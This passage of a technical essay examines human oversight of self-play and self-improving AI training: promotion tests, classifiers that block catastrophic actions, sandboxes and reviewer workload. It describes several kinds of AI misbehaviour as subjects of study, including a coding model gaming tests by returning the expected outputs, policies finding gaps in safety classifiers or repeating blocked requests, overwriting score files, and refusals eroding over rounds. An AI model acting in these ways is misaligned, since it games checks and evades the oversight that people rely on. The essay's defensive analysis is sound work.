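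DPO improved the model when the comparisons were always right, so the method was not at fault in general. One setting limits how far training can move the model from its starting point. When comparisons are unreliable, a loose limit lets the model learn the reviewers' errors, and a tight one keeps it from unlearning the errors in the original examples. Newer versions of DPO may cope better. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adjusts the weight of comparisons that conflict with the model's own ranking, and it worked well when 10–30% of the labels had been flipped. But hurried people tend to repeat the same kinds of mistake, and three earlier versions of DPO designed for noisy labels helped little in Ye's experiments.

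The comparisons mattered even though many were wrong. When Ye and colleagues let the models' answers replace existing ones without comparing them, performance fell in all four settings. Self-play systems that keep adding their own output to a store may face the same risk.

This method would have suited J-Zero, because most of its judge's subtask labels pointed the wrong way early in the run. People could have compared a sample of those pairs and reversed the wrong labels. They may not need to check every label. *DE-Venus* (2026), a framework for training with little labelled data, tracks how often the model solves each question during training and keeps the unlabelled questions whose record resembles that of a small, trusted set.

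The comparison with self-play is limited because label refinement trains a new model from scratch each time, whereas a self-play run normally continues from the current policy. Repairing the store changes what the policy learns next, but the policy keeps what it learned from the bad data until later training replaces it.

### Steering and approving

Engineers at Meta have shown how people can adjust a long automated run while it continues. In *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026), a language model proposes changes to the program that ranks suggestions in a large search service. The system trains a version with each change, tests it, and keeps the change if the score improves enough. The language model stays fixed, so this is not self-play, but people face the same problem of overseeing a system that makes hundreds of decisions between their own. The main campaign tried 1,097 candidates in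 31 days and kept 325.

Li, Liang and Raj describe four ways in which engineers intervened over two versions of the system:

- They added ideas to a file that the agent reads when progress stalled.
- They listed directions that had failed. The agent had tried eight changes to the training algorithm's settings without a single success before an engineer pointed it towards the model's architecture.
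- They replaced a misleading objective. The original score measured how well the ranker predicted clicks, and it rewarded the ranker for easy cases in which users were simply navigating to something they already had in mind. The new score put 70% of the weight on what users did after clicking.
- They tightened limits on training so that the resulting models would be practical to use.

According to the paper, none of these interventions paused the loop, and each took effect on the next pass. However, the new objective was introduced along with a redesigned system, so it is weaker evidence for changing a goal mid-run. The share of candidates kept rose from 15.6% to 29.6% between the versions, but this can't be credited to the interventions because the search budget and the objective that defined success had also changed.

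These engineers were *steering* the run, which means changing what it will do next. *Approving* means deciding whether to use something the run has already produced. An engineer who is steering can't inspect the results she wants to influence, because they don't exist yet, and the run continues whether or not she acts. She needs to know what the run has been trying and why it fails. When deciding whether to approve a candidate, she can examine it and needs to know how it behaves, but refusing it is not enough to tell the system what to do differently.

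Meta's engineers steered during the campaign, then reviewed the final model and tested it on live users. The number of searches rose by 0.23%, but the search page became slower to appear. The objective did not include speed, so the agent was not optimising for it, and better steering towards that objective would not have exposed the problem. The engineers accepted the delay in exchange for the improvement. Someone approving the objective a month earlier could not have made that decision, because nobody knew about the delay yet.

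### Changing the scoring rule in round 20

Correcting an objective mid-run is harder than adding an idea to a file, because people also use the scores to follow the run. Suppose the company in the 50-round example gives its coding model a score of 1 for a program that passes the tests in the task and 0 otherwise. In round 20, a reviewer notices that some programs just return the outputs the tests expect. The company adds a second set of tests that the solver can't see, and from round 21 a program must pass both sets to score 1. The average score drops from 0.70 to 0.50.

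The stricter rule explains some of the drop, but the policy may also have become worse, or the tasks harder. The tasks can change because the proposer's reward depends on the solver's success. Under Absolute Zero's formula, if adding hidden tests lowers the solver's success rate on a task from 90% to 60%, the proposer's reward for that task rises from 0.1 to 0.4. So an edit meant to change only how the solver is scored also changes what the proposer writes.

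School testing has the same difficulty, and the National Academies' *Setting New Standards* (2017) quotes the maxim "When measuring change, do not change the measure." The US national assessment sometimes has to change its tests anyway, as curricula change. It can continue the old trend line if the difference is negligible, start a new one if the difference is large, or report both for a few years. In 2005 it started a new line for 12th-grade mathematics and continued the old one for the younger grades.

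Reporting both is much easier in self-play. Pupils from 1992 can't sit a new test, but the company can load the policy it saved in round 10. It needs a fixed set of tasks that the proposer did not write, and it should mark every answer under both rules. With 500 tasks and 8 attempts at each, testing one version takes 4,000 attempts, or 5% of a round. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

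| Version | Score under the old rule | Score under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Round 10 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Round 20 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Round 22 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Between rounds 10 and 20, the old score rose by 0.15 and the new one by only 0.02, so most of the apparent progress came from the trick. By round 22, the old score had fallen and the new one had risen, which is what the company should hope for. Neither score is enough by itself. Berner and colleagues rated all versions of OpenAI Five under the game's final rules, and they note that this was unfair to earlier versions, which had trained under different rules.

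The company must also decide whether to continue from round 20 or go back. Berner's team made more than twenty major changes without starting again, using techniques that let a trained policy continue in an altered game or with a larger network. They roughly estimated that restarting each time would have stretched the project from 10 months to 40. Afterwards they trained a new program from scratch under the final rules. It took two months and about a fifth of the computing power, and it won more than 98% of its games against the original. This suggests that earlier training conditions can leave a policy with a lasting handicap. It is only indirect evidence about scoring rules, because most of the changes were to the game, the program's inputs and its network.

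Test scores may not reveal such a handicap. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that the way a model's earlier training assigned rewards changed how fast it learned from later training. Two models with equal scores could therefore need different amounts of training before a correction worked. It is not yet clear that this holds for large models, but the company could test it by training the round-10 and round-20 versions for two rounds each under the new rule and seeing which improves faster. The trial is worth running because it takes only a day, even if the versions are trained one after the other, while going back to round 10 would discard two and a half days of training. If the trick first appeared in round 15, going back would also remove it, whereas continuing from round 20 would mean waiting for the policy to unlearn it.

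### What careful terms still miss

People can set terms only for problems they have thought of. Nobody at Meta wrote speed into the objective, for example. Once such a problem comes to light, one edit can address it in every later round, so this is a good stage for fixing known faults. New faults are hard to discover here. The reviewer in round 20 found the trick by reading programs, and more work on the original formula would not have shown her how the solver was passing the tests.

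General rules can also permit individual actions that are harmful. For example, a program that has to save its results to disk needs write permission, which it can use to overwrite the score file. Whether a write is harmful depends on which file it changes, and the run may create that file long after anyone last reviewed the rules.

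## Blocking single actions during training

A person who sees a proposed file write before it happens can check which file it would change and stop it. Reviewing each action takes effort, so it makes sense only for irreversible harm that happens during training. A bad move in a self-play game of Go harms nobody. If a coding model overwrites a file that has a backup, an engineer can restore it at the end of the round. But if the model sends customers' data to an outside server during a round, refusing to promote the candidate afterward will not get the data back.

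In the main experiments on blocking, a single policy learned by trial and error in video games or on robots. None of these experiments used self-play, but self-play policies also learn by trial and error, which makes irreversible harm hard to avoid.

### Learning without a single catastrophe

A policy that learns by trial and error normally finds out that an action is disastrous by taking it, or one much like it. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, asked whether a person could prevent even the first such mistake. They let the person decide what counts as catastrophic, namely anything unacceptable even from a complete beginner. A car that is learning to drive may go too slowly, but it may not hit a pedestrian. Their scheme works like this:

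1. The policy proposes an action. If the person judges it catastrophic, they substitute a safe one, and the policy receives a penalty in place of its usual reward.
2. The software records every proposal and whether the person blocked it.
3. After about four hours, the researchers pause the game and use this record to train a classifier, a model that sorts proposals into safe and catastrophic.
4. The classifier takes over the blocking for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training, with the game at full speed.

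The software blocks every proposed action that the classifier scores above a threshold. A low threshold means few misses but many false alarms, and too many false alarms can stop the policy from learning the game. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the policy can learn.

They tested the scheme on three Atari games, with two of the researchers as overseers. Nothing in an Atari game is a real catastrophe, so they chose one outcome in each game to treat as a catastrophe. In Pong, it was moving the paddle into a zone at the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was shooting the player's own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, it was losing a life on the first level, usually by touching the Coyote that chases the player.

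Without oversight, the policies caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With blocking, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, and the policies still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame (one image of the game). At the lower rate, 16 million frames would still contain about 1,600 deaths.

An earlier Road Runner classifier had done much worse. The policy could replay part of the first level by dying at the right moment, and it scored more there than on the harder second level. The classifier blocked the usual way of dying. After 16 million frames, the policy found another way. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote. This position looked unlike others in the game, which is probably why the classifier missed it. The death rate rose almost to the level without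 oversight.

The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames used to train the classifier, and retrained it. The average death rate fell twentyfold, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. This suggests checking existing labels before collecting more.

The Road Runner policy kept finding gaps in its classifier because it earned points for dying. The policy in the original Pong run had no such incentive, so Saunders and colleagues tested the Pong classifier on other policies, including one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The classifier blocked every attempt to enter it. A classifier for a simple, clearly visible danger may therefore keep working through many rounds of self-play, while one for a varied danger needs new labels as the policy's behaviour changes.

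### Why penalties were not enough

Blocking would be needed only temporarily if the policy learned from the penalties and no longer needed the classifier. Saunders and colleagues tested this by keeping the penalties but removing the blocking once the person had finished overseeing the training. In all three games, the policy kept causing catastrophes at a low rate.

In Pong, the policy kept attempting catastrophic actions because of forgetting. Once it avoided the forbidden zone, it stopped getting examples that showed the zone was bad, and further training could erase what it had learned. Even after the policy had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. The attempts stopped completely only when the researchers froze the policy and removed the randomness from its choices. Self-play never freezes the policy for long,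 so a company should keep the classifier running even after many rounds without an incident.

### What the examples cost

The person has to label safe actions as well as catastrophic ones, because nobody knows in advance which will come next. The time needed is therefore:

labour = time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, a label took 0.8 seconds on average, the untrained policy attempted a catastrophe once in every 166 observations, and the classifier needed 120 catastrophes to learn from. Multiplying these gives 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, of labeling.

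Once the policy had learned to avoid the zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. If it had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or 333 eight-hour working days. Each example would have taken 22 hours of watching instead of just over two minutes. A safer policy means more work for the overseer, because the classifier needs as many examples as before and the person must watch far more harmless actions to find them.

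Some dangers take a lot of human time to oversee, even with a clumsy policy, because the policy takes so long to reach them. Saunders and colleagues estimated that in Montezuma's Revenge, a game of many rooms where the player can fall off ledges, a policy might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges. At Pong's 0.8 seconds per frame, a person would have to watch for two and a half years.

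The obvious remedy is to collect the examples early or arrange for more of them. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) did both in simulated movement tasks. They withheld the collision penalty during labelling so that the policy would not learn to avoid obstacles too soon, and they started some attempts right next to an obstacle. Each label took about 0.1 seconds because collisions were easy to recognise. Labelling took about three hours for the simpler tasks and five for a four-legged walker.

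A company could do the same with a coding model by giving it false passwords and tempting files in a sealed environment. The company should start early, because in Zhang's experiments the reward for correct code soon made harmful attempts rare. The table compares the costs; the figures for the coding model are invented.

| Policy | Time per label | Observations per catastrophe | Catastrophes needed | Labour |
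|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, untrained | 0.8 s | 166 | 120 | 4.4 hours |
| Pong, already careful | 0.8 s | 100,000 | 120 | 2,667 hours |
| Coding model, ordinary tasks | 5 s | 10,000 | 120 | 1,667 hours |
| Coding model, planted temptations | 5 s | 20 | 120 | 3.3 hours |

The company in the 50-round example has 200 reviewer-hours, which is enough only for the planted version. That version can miss temptations people don't think to plant, such as the top right-hand corner in Road Runner, which nobody had thought of.

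A classifier that catches 99% of dangerous commands may still miss too many. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous and each attempt runs one command, the 4 million attempts in the run contain 400 dangerous commands, and the classifier lets four through. Four misses would be an excellent result if the commands only delete files that have backups, but unacceptable if they leak customer data.

### Robots and human takeovers

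Robots can break real objects, and they can't avoid this problem by training only in simulation. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained robot arms with a system called HIL-SERL. A person watches the arm and can take control at any moment with a hand-held device, steer it out of trouble and hand control back. The software saves these corrections as training examples. The policy learns from them and from its own attempts, and it earns a reward only when it completes the task.

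After training, the policies succeeded in every test without human help. The tasks included inserting a memory card into a computer and assembling a shelf. Most took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training, though fitting a timing belt took 6. Policies that only imitated people succeeded 49.7% of the time on average, although on most tasks they had learned from a similar amount of human correction. When the researchers replaced the live corrections with ten times as many demonstrations recorded beforehand, success fell to 48% on the memory card and to zero on a car dashboard, but stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan.

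These results are impressive, but they mostly concern teaching. People took over when the arm was stuck or heading for a state it couldn't recover from, while a separate controller limited its movements on contact tasks. Each task was tested 100 times, and a policy that fails 3% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of passing every test. A 3% failure rate is acceptable for assembling shelves, but would be too high if each failure injured someone.

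Later systems have automated much of the teaching. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded a person doing each task once. Their software guides the robot arm back when it strays more than two centimetres from the recorded path, and replays part of the recording when the arm gets stuck. Their method needed no more training time than HIL-SERL on five of six tasks.

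Liu and colleagues switch off this guidance once the policy completes a task with fewer than ten interventions, because the demonstration may not show the best method and constant guidance would keep the policy from finding a better one. This is sensible when interventions are meant to teach, but it would be a mistake when they are meant to prevent irreversible harm, given that the Pong policy kept returning to forbidden actions after it had mastered the game. An engineer who copies this design should decide which interventions serve each purpose and switch off only those meant for teaching.

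### Who triggers the takeover

In HIL-SERL, the person decides when to step in. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, contrasts this with systems in which the robot requests help. Human-triggered takeover requires someone to watch all the time, even if they rarely act. If the machine triggers the takeover instead, that person can do other work, but they won't be alerted to dangers the machine doesn't detect.

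One common method trains several versions of the policy and calls the person when their proposed actions differ too much, which is treated as a sign of uncertainty. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, found that this method can miss dangers and also call for help when none is needed. In a driving simulator, it gave no warning of the danger created when the car ahead suddenly turned right. Later it called for help while the policy was handling a curve well.

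Cai and colleagues instead trained the trigger to predict when the policy's action would differ from the expert's. With 2,000 steps of expert attention, the resulting policy completed 82% of test drives, compared with 58% and 60% for two uncertainty-based methods. Two human-triggered methods reached 61% and 62%, partly because every step the expert spent watching counted toward the 2,000-step limit.

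However, the "expert" was another trained policy that could respond instantly. A person called on in the middle of a drive first has to work out what is going on. Self-play has an advantage here because software can usually pause an attempt while the person catches up.

Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *UniIntervene* that most human effort in this kind of robot training goes into attempts that are safe but making no progress. Their system estimates how close the robot is to finishing. When progress stalls for several steps, the system steers the robot towards a promising state from an earlier attempt. A brief drop in the estimate doesn't trigger this, because a robot often has to let go of an object to get a better grip.

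On five tasks with a real robot, people controlled 14.6% of the training steps, down from 34.3% with HIL-SERL alone. Success rose from 81% to 88%, but with 100 test attempts for each method, that difference could easily be due to chance. The reduction in human labour is the more convincing result. A coding company could likewise let software restart stalled attempts and have its reviewers handle the dangerous ones, provided the software does not treat an attempt as safe just because it has stalled.

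### Approval at irreversible steps

Some coding agents already need approval for certain actions. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, examined 50 published designs for loops in which an agent works, checks its results and continues without a new instruction each time. Eighteen of the designs (36%) included human approval, mostly for actions that were destructive, spent money, affected a live system or reached the outside world. People seldom judged ordinary work, and only one design used a person as its main check on the results.

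Macedo classified the designs himself, and they all came from one public catalogue. They also describe what people planned, so we can't learn from them whether anybody reads the requests carefully. Still, the pattern is sensible, because a test may catch a bad file edit and let the agent try again, but an email can't be recalled once it is sent.

Irreversible actions seem to be rare. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed nearly a million actions that customers' agents had taken through Anthropic's models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. A model made these judgements from limited context, and some of the actions may have been simulated.

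Even this small share would create a lot of work in the 50-round example. If each of a round's 80,000 attempts runs one command and 0.8% of the commands are irreversible, reviewers get 640 requests. Spending all 4 of their hours per round on these requests would give them 22.5 seconds for each and no time to check the candidate. A self-play run should need far fewer irreversible actions than a working agent does, because it doesn't have to do things like email customers. If a run produces hundreds per round, the company should first ask why the training environment permits them.

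Another option is a classifier like the one in the Atari experiments. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced manual approval with a classifier by default for most subscribers using its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users had been approving 97% of requests, and the classifier did at least as well as manual review on every measure the company tested. The high approval rate may partly reflect inattention, but most requests were probably harmless. As described in Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the user gets an approval request if the agent keeps attempting actions that the classifier blocks. This rule is also useful for training, since repeated attempts may mean that the classifier is wrong or that the policy is searching for a way around it.

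Cursor, which makes a coding tool, tests its classifier by giving it the same case several times. If the classifier allows the action six times and blocks it four, its instructions are usually too vague. Such inconsistency is dangerous when the action is irreversible, because a policy that repeats a blocked request may eventually get it approved.

### Harms that start earlier

Blocking an action just before a catastrophe works only if the catastrophe can still be avoided at that point. Saunders and colleagues deliberately chose catastrophes that met this condition. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier, when the paddle moves too far from where the ball will arrive. To block that mistake, the overseer would have to be good at Pong as well as able to recognise a forbidden zone.

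Xu and colleagues tested this limit with a task in which a puck must reach a target without entering a forbidden area. Last-moment blocking worked when the puck could stop in a single step, but failed when it braked so weakly that stopping from full speed took about 13 steps.

Their own method predicts the puck's next several positions with a learned model of how it moves. The classifier checks each predicted position, and if one looks catastrophic, a planning program takes over while there is still time to brake. This almost eliminated catastrophes in both versions. Somebody must know roughly how early the trouble starts so that the model predicts far enough ahead, but predicting further than necessary brought little extra benefit.

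Software actions can also have delayed effects. A coding model might write a script that deletes a shared folder, give it an ordinary name, and run it ten steps later. A reviewer who sees only the command to run the script has no reason to object. The company could first run the command in a disposable copy of the system and show the reviewer which files changed. This is often better than a learned prediction because the copy runs the actual program. But it can't show what would happen after an email or a payment left the system.

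Some harms, such as the gradual weakening of refusals in the Absolute Zero models, are not caused by any single action. Blocking cannot prevent these harms, so the company has to test each candidate for them.

### Actions too fast to watch

Saunders and colleagues put the minimum time for a human judgement at 0.1 seconds, so people cannot block actions in tasks that are inherently faster. One HIL-SERL task was to knock a single block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. Luo and colleagues did not attempt live corrections because the stroke is over before anyone could usefully intervene. They recorded 30 demonstrations beforehand, and the trained policy succeeded in all 100 tests. People can contribute a lot to a fast task, but they have to do it before the action starts, through demonstrations or limits on force and speed.

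With one command per attempt, the company's coding model runs 80,000 commands in six hours of self-play, or nearly four per second. Most of these commands can wait for review, because the software can hold one attempt for an hour while thousands of others continue, so the main constraint is the reviewers' time. A model that trains on live financial trades would be an exception, because the price may change before the reviewer answers. Holding such a trade changes what the policy learns about trading, so it would be better to train the model in a simulated market.

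### When a sandbox makes blocking unnecessary

A *sandbox* is an isolated environment in which a program can run without affecting anything outside. If a coding model deletes every file in its sandbox, the software throws the sandbox away and starts another. Nobody has to block the deletion, because it does no lasting harm. This is enough for a self-play run if four things are true:

- The sandbox has no connection to the internet or to other machines that matter.
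- It contains no real passwords, customer data or other secrets.
- The software replaces it after each attempt, so that nothing left behind can affect the next one.
- The program that marks the attempts, and the file that holds the scores, are outside it.

Absolute Zero's puzzles could meet all four conditions, since their short programs need no network access or lasting files. Tasks based on real software are harder to isolate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because people have to configure each new capability and some tasks need access to the network or the host machine. For training, a company can often copy the necessary software into the sandbox beforehand. This is tedious, but someone has to do it only once per type of task, whereas people have to keep approving actions for as long as the model runs.

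If a task needs one outside connection, the company can keep the sandbox for everything else and require approval at that connection. Cursor reports that isolation and lists of permitted commands cover many actions, so its classifier reviews only a small share. Sandboxing and approval work well together because the sandbox reduces the number of requests, and a reviewer who receives three a day can investigate each one properly.

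A sandbox contains the effects of an action but does not stop the policy from learning to repeat it. If deleting the tests earns a higher score, training will reinforce the deletion even though no real file was lost. The scoring program therefore has to detect and penalise such actions. Penalties did not make the Pong policy reliable, so the company should also assume that a policy trained in a sandbox may try the same actions once it has access to real files.

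Blocking can hide a policy's tendency to attempt catastrophic actions from anyone who looks only at outcomes. With the classifier in place, the Pong policy caused no catastrophes, but it still attempted one about once every 80 games. Engineers should log blocked attempts and give the log to whoever decides whether to promote the candidate, particularly if it will later run without the classifier.

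## Approving an update before it takes effect

Whoever receives the log of blocked attempts must decide whether a finished candidate should replace the current version, which can mean the version that training continues from or the version that customers use. The company can also change the procedure that produces candidates. A single approval often covers all three changes, although a mistake has different consequences in each case.

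### Continuing, releasing and changing the procedure

If the company continues training from a bad candidate, it wastes computing time and may pass a fault on to later rounds, but it doesn't yet expose customers to the fault, as releasing the candidate would. If it changes the training procedure, for instance by adopting a new reward or promotion test, it affects every later candidate, and it can't test those candidates beforehand because they don't exist yet.

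Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) make similar distinctions in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of systems that improve themselves. Their example is a coding agent that keeps submitting untested work. An instruction to run the tests first would change how the agent works, while a new rule for selecting training examples would change how it learns. The agent could also revise the procedure that produces such rules, for example by searching over several rules instead of making one adjustment. Testing the agent before and after is enough to judge the instruction. To judge the revised procedure, Pu and colleagues would run the old and new procedures from the same starting point, with the same total resources, and compare the agents each produces.

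A version that deserves release may still be a poor starting point for training. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied sixteen agents that had evolved through changes to their prompts, tools or code while the underlying model stayed fixed. Only eleven of them succeeded more often than their starting versions. The agents were divided into four groups of four, and each produced three further candidates by the same method. In every group, an agent other than the highest-scoring one produced the largest average improvement. The study did not involve self-play, and a weaker agent may simply have more room to improve, but the result is a reason not to use one score to decide both whether to release a version and whether to train from it.

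In Absolute Zero, approving a candidate for release is especially easy to confuse with approving it for further training, because one model both proposes and solves the problems. An engineer who continues training from a candidate also accepts the problems it will write next. A candidate that solves problems well but proposes dull ones could be fine to release but a poor starting point for further training.

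The company in the 50-round example decides up to 50 times whether to continue from a candidate, but it may release only four versions. If automatic tests make the routine decisions about continuing, reviewers could spend up to 50 hours on each release instead of 4 hours on each candidate.

### AlphaGo Zero's test and its removal

AlphaGo Zero had an automatic promotion test. After every 1,000 training steps, the software saved a candidate and had it play 400 games against the best version so far. If the candidate won more than 55% of them, it became the new best version and generated the self-play games that followed. Silver and colleagues set the threshold above 50% so that a candidate would rarely be promoted by luck alone.

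A candidate exactly as strong as its opponent would win more than 220 of 400 games only about 2% of the time. However, a candidate with a true winning rate of 52% would pass only about 10% of the time. Rejecting such slightly stronger candidates mattered little for AlphaGo Zero, because training continued from the latest network whether or not it had passed. The test only determined which network generated the self-play games.

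AlphaZero dropped AlphaGo Zero's test of new networks and always used its latest network to generate games. It won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. The programs also differed in other ways, so this result doesn't show that dropping the test helped, but the test clearly wasn't essential. A slightly worse network produces slightly worse games for a while, but the rules of Go still score them correctly. An engineer can't count on the harm staying this limited when the judge is a trained model, or when each new version goes straight to customers.

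### CARE: four checks before promotion

A system at the food-delivery company Meituan combines automatic tests with human approval. In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) describe training a customer-service model with 31 billion parameters to replace GPT-5.4, which the company had been using. An outside AI model looks for the first wrong decision in each of the new model's failed conversations. Once a suggested repair has been verified, the customer-service model tries that decision again and learns from a frozen copy of itself that has seen the repair. The teacher is a copy of the model, as in self-play, but the tasks come from real customers.

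A candidate then goes through four checks:

1. It handles 559 simulated cases, with a simulated customer and a simulated order system. It passes a case only if it takes the required steps, does nothing forbidden and leaves the order in the right state. Telling the customer that a refund has gone through doesn't count unless the refund was actually carried out.
2. The inspection process examines those same conversations for errors, including bad wording that the simulation ignores. The average of the simulation pass rate and the share of conversations without a confirmed failure must be at least as high as for the current version.
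3. The candidate serves some real customers while GPT-5.4 serves the rest, and the team compares their satisfaction ratings.
4. A person approves the promotion.

The cold-start model, V0, learned from past conversations, and each of the next five versions came from one round of learning from failures.

| Version | Simulated cases passed | Conversations with a confirmed failure | Combined score | Customer satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 |
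|---|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | 93.0% | 6.42% | 93.29 | −4.6 points |
| V1 | 93.1% | 4.35% | 94.39 | −8.0 points |
| V2 | 94.6% | 4.72% | 94.93 | −4.9 points |
| V3 | 95.3% | 4.47% | 95.42 | −3.1 points |
| V4 | 95.2% | 4.11% | 95.53 | +0.3 points |
| V5 | 94.1% | 1.97% | 96.07 | +1.7 points |

The failure rate fell by more than two thirds, and satisfaction rose from clearly below GPT-5.4's to about equal. V4 and V5 scored slightly above GPT-5.4 on satisfaction, but those differences are well within chance. The software around the model also changed between versions, so the model's training may not explain all of the trend.

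Using two measures protected the team from a bad candidate. When they tried DPO on the same repairs, the model learned to hand every conversation to a human in its first reply. Its failure rate was only 1.88%, the second lowest of the variants they trained, because it did very little that could go wrong. But it passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases, and its combined score fell to 56.61.

In an average, gains on one measure can also offset losses on another. Compared with V4, V5 had about 12 fewer conversations with a confirmed failure but failed about six more simulated cases. That is probably a good trade if the extra failures are clumsy refunds, and a bad one if they include something the company must never do. The combined score doesn't distinguish between these kinds of failure, so somebody has to read those cases.

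This would be a sensible job for the person who approves the promotion, but it is hard to tell what that person added. Jiang and colleagues compare training methods, not promotion with and without human approval, and all six versions in their results went into service. V1 beat V0 on the combined score, but its satisfaction gap with GPT-5.4 was wider, and the promotion rule sets no numerical limit on that gap. Ratings were sparse, so the widening could be chance. A cautious reviewer might still have kept V1 away from customers while letting the team train V2 from it, as they did.

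The human approval also comes late, because some real customers have already dealt with the candidate during the online comparison. A company that wants a person to prevent harm to customers needs an approval before that comparison as well. To find out whether the approvals are useful, it could record the outcome the automatic checks alone would have produced, along with the reviewer's decision and reason, and follow up on cases where the outcome and the decision differ.

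V5 was also the best of four training configurations that the team scored on the same 559 cases. The highest of several scores tends to reflect some luck as well as quality, and a self-play run can have many more candidates to choose from.

### Fifty chances to be lucky

Suppose that none of the company's 50 candidates is better than the version it would replace, and that the promotion test passes a worthless candidate 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false promotion is:

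1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.92

On average, 2.5 worthless candidates would pass. A test with a 5% error rate sounds strict, and for a single decision it is.

Many self-improving agents use a much weaker test and keep any change that raises the score. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured the effect of this rule when the agent reuses one small set of questions. Another language model proposed edits to the instructions of models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and each edit was tested on the same 40 questions. One extra correct answer raised the score by 2.5 points, and answers varied from one attempt to the next, so the score could rise by chance. No large improvement was available, but the agents still accepted 13 to 21 edits per run. On 120 new questions, between 72% and 100% of the accepted edits brought no gain, and the smallest model ended up 4.9 points worse than it had started.

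ZayxShawn proposes a test that works like a series of bets. The candidate and the current version answer the same questions, and the test ignores every question that both get right or both get wrong. A running total starts at 1. The test multiplies it by 1.5 whenever only the candidate is right and by 0.5 whenever only the current version is right. The candidate is promoted if the total reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row (1.5⁸ is about 25.6) or ten wins and one loss. A candidate that is no better than the current version has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching that total, so the test can stop as soon as a candidate reaches it.

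With this test, the agents accepted less than one edit per run in the same conditions. The test misses some real progress. In a run where about 18 points of improvement were available, it captured 14, with no false promotions. The simple rule captured all 18, but 17% of the edits it accepted were false. These experiments used one family of small models and three to five runs per setting, so the exact rates will not carry over, but the problem doesn't depend on the model. *SAGE* (2026) adds a similar paired comparison and significance test to a system that edits an agent's skills.

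The 1 in 20 limit applies to each candidate separately, so 50 worthless candidates could still produce a false promotion up to 92% of the time. ZayxShawn does not correct for the number of candidates, partly because an open-ended run has no fixed number. The company knows it will have 50, so it could lower the limit to 1 in 1,000 for each, cutting the risk over the whole run to about 5%. The total would then have to reach 1,000, or 18 wins in a row instead of eight, and the test would often run out of questions before confirming a small real gain.

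Candidates can come to fit the test, which is a larger problem than bad luck. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), agents that write formal mathematical proofs rewrote their own code over many generations. In one run, selection always used the same 76 problems, and the two highest-scoring agents solved 32.0% and 26.6% of a held-out test. In another, the problems grew harder as the agents improved, and the best agent solved 45.1%. The comparison somewhat favours the second run, because 45.1% is the best held-out result among several agents. Still, the agents in the first run kept changing their code around the same narrow set of solutions.

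Extra computing can also make an update look better than it is. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that had evolved the software around a fixed model outperformed simpler methods that used more computing on each task. Given comparable budgets, the evolved agents did no better on a benchmark of command-line tasks. A promotion test should therefore give the old and new versions the same number of attempts and the same amount of time.

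The company can reduce these risks by keeping one held-out test that nobody opens until a release decision. With a 5% error rate, the test has a 19% chance of passing at least one worthless version over four release decisions, compared with 92% over 50. Separating the decision to continue training from the decision to release also helps, because wrongly promoting a version during training usually wastes only some time.

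### Small losses that add up

A candidate can also be slightly worse in a way that no single test would notice. If each of 50 updates loses 1% of a safety property, 0.99⁵⁰ or about 61% of it remains at the end. Take a model that at first refuses 95% of harmful requests:

| Round | Harmful requests refused | Loss since the previous round | Loss since round 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | | |
| 1 | 94.1% | 0.9 points | 0.9 points |
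| 6 | 89.4% | 0.9 points | 5.6 points |
| 10 | 85.9% | 0.9 points | 9.1 points |
| 50 | 57.5% | 0.6 points | 37.5 points |

On a test of 400 requests, two equally safe models can easily differ by a point or two, so a rule that allows a loss of 2 points from the previous version would be reasonable for any one update. But that rule would pass all 50 updates unless chance variation pushed one past the limit. A rule that also allows at most 5 points below round 0 would stop the run around round 6. The Absolute Zero models lost their refusals gradually, so this pattern is realistic, even though the 1% figure is invented.

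The early version has to stay fixed. If engineers replace it with a later version every few rounds, the loss starts accumulating again from the new baseline. If there is a good reason to change the baseline, such as the company deliberately changing what the model should refuse, a person should explicitly approve the new one.

A rising average can mask losses in ordinary skills as well. All sixteen agents in *Beneath the Surface* lost some tasks that their starting versions could do. The researchers ran each version eight times on every task and counted a task as covered if at least one run succeeded. One agent raised its average success rate on 97 banking tasks by 5.2 points while gaining coverage of 13 tasks and losing coverage of 10.

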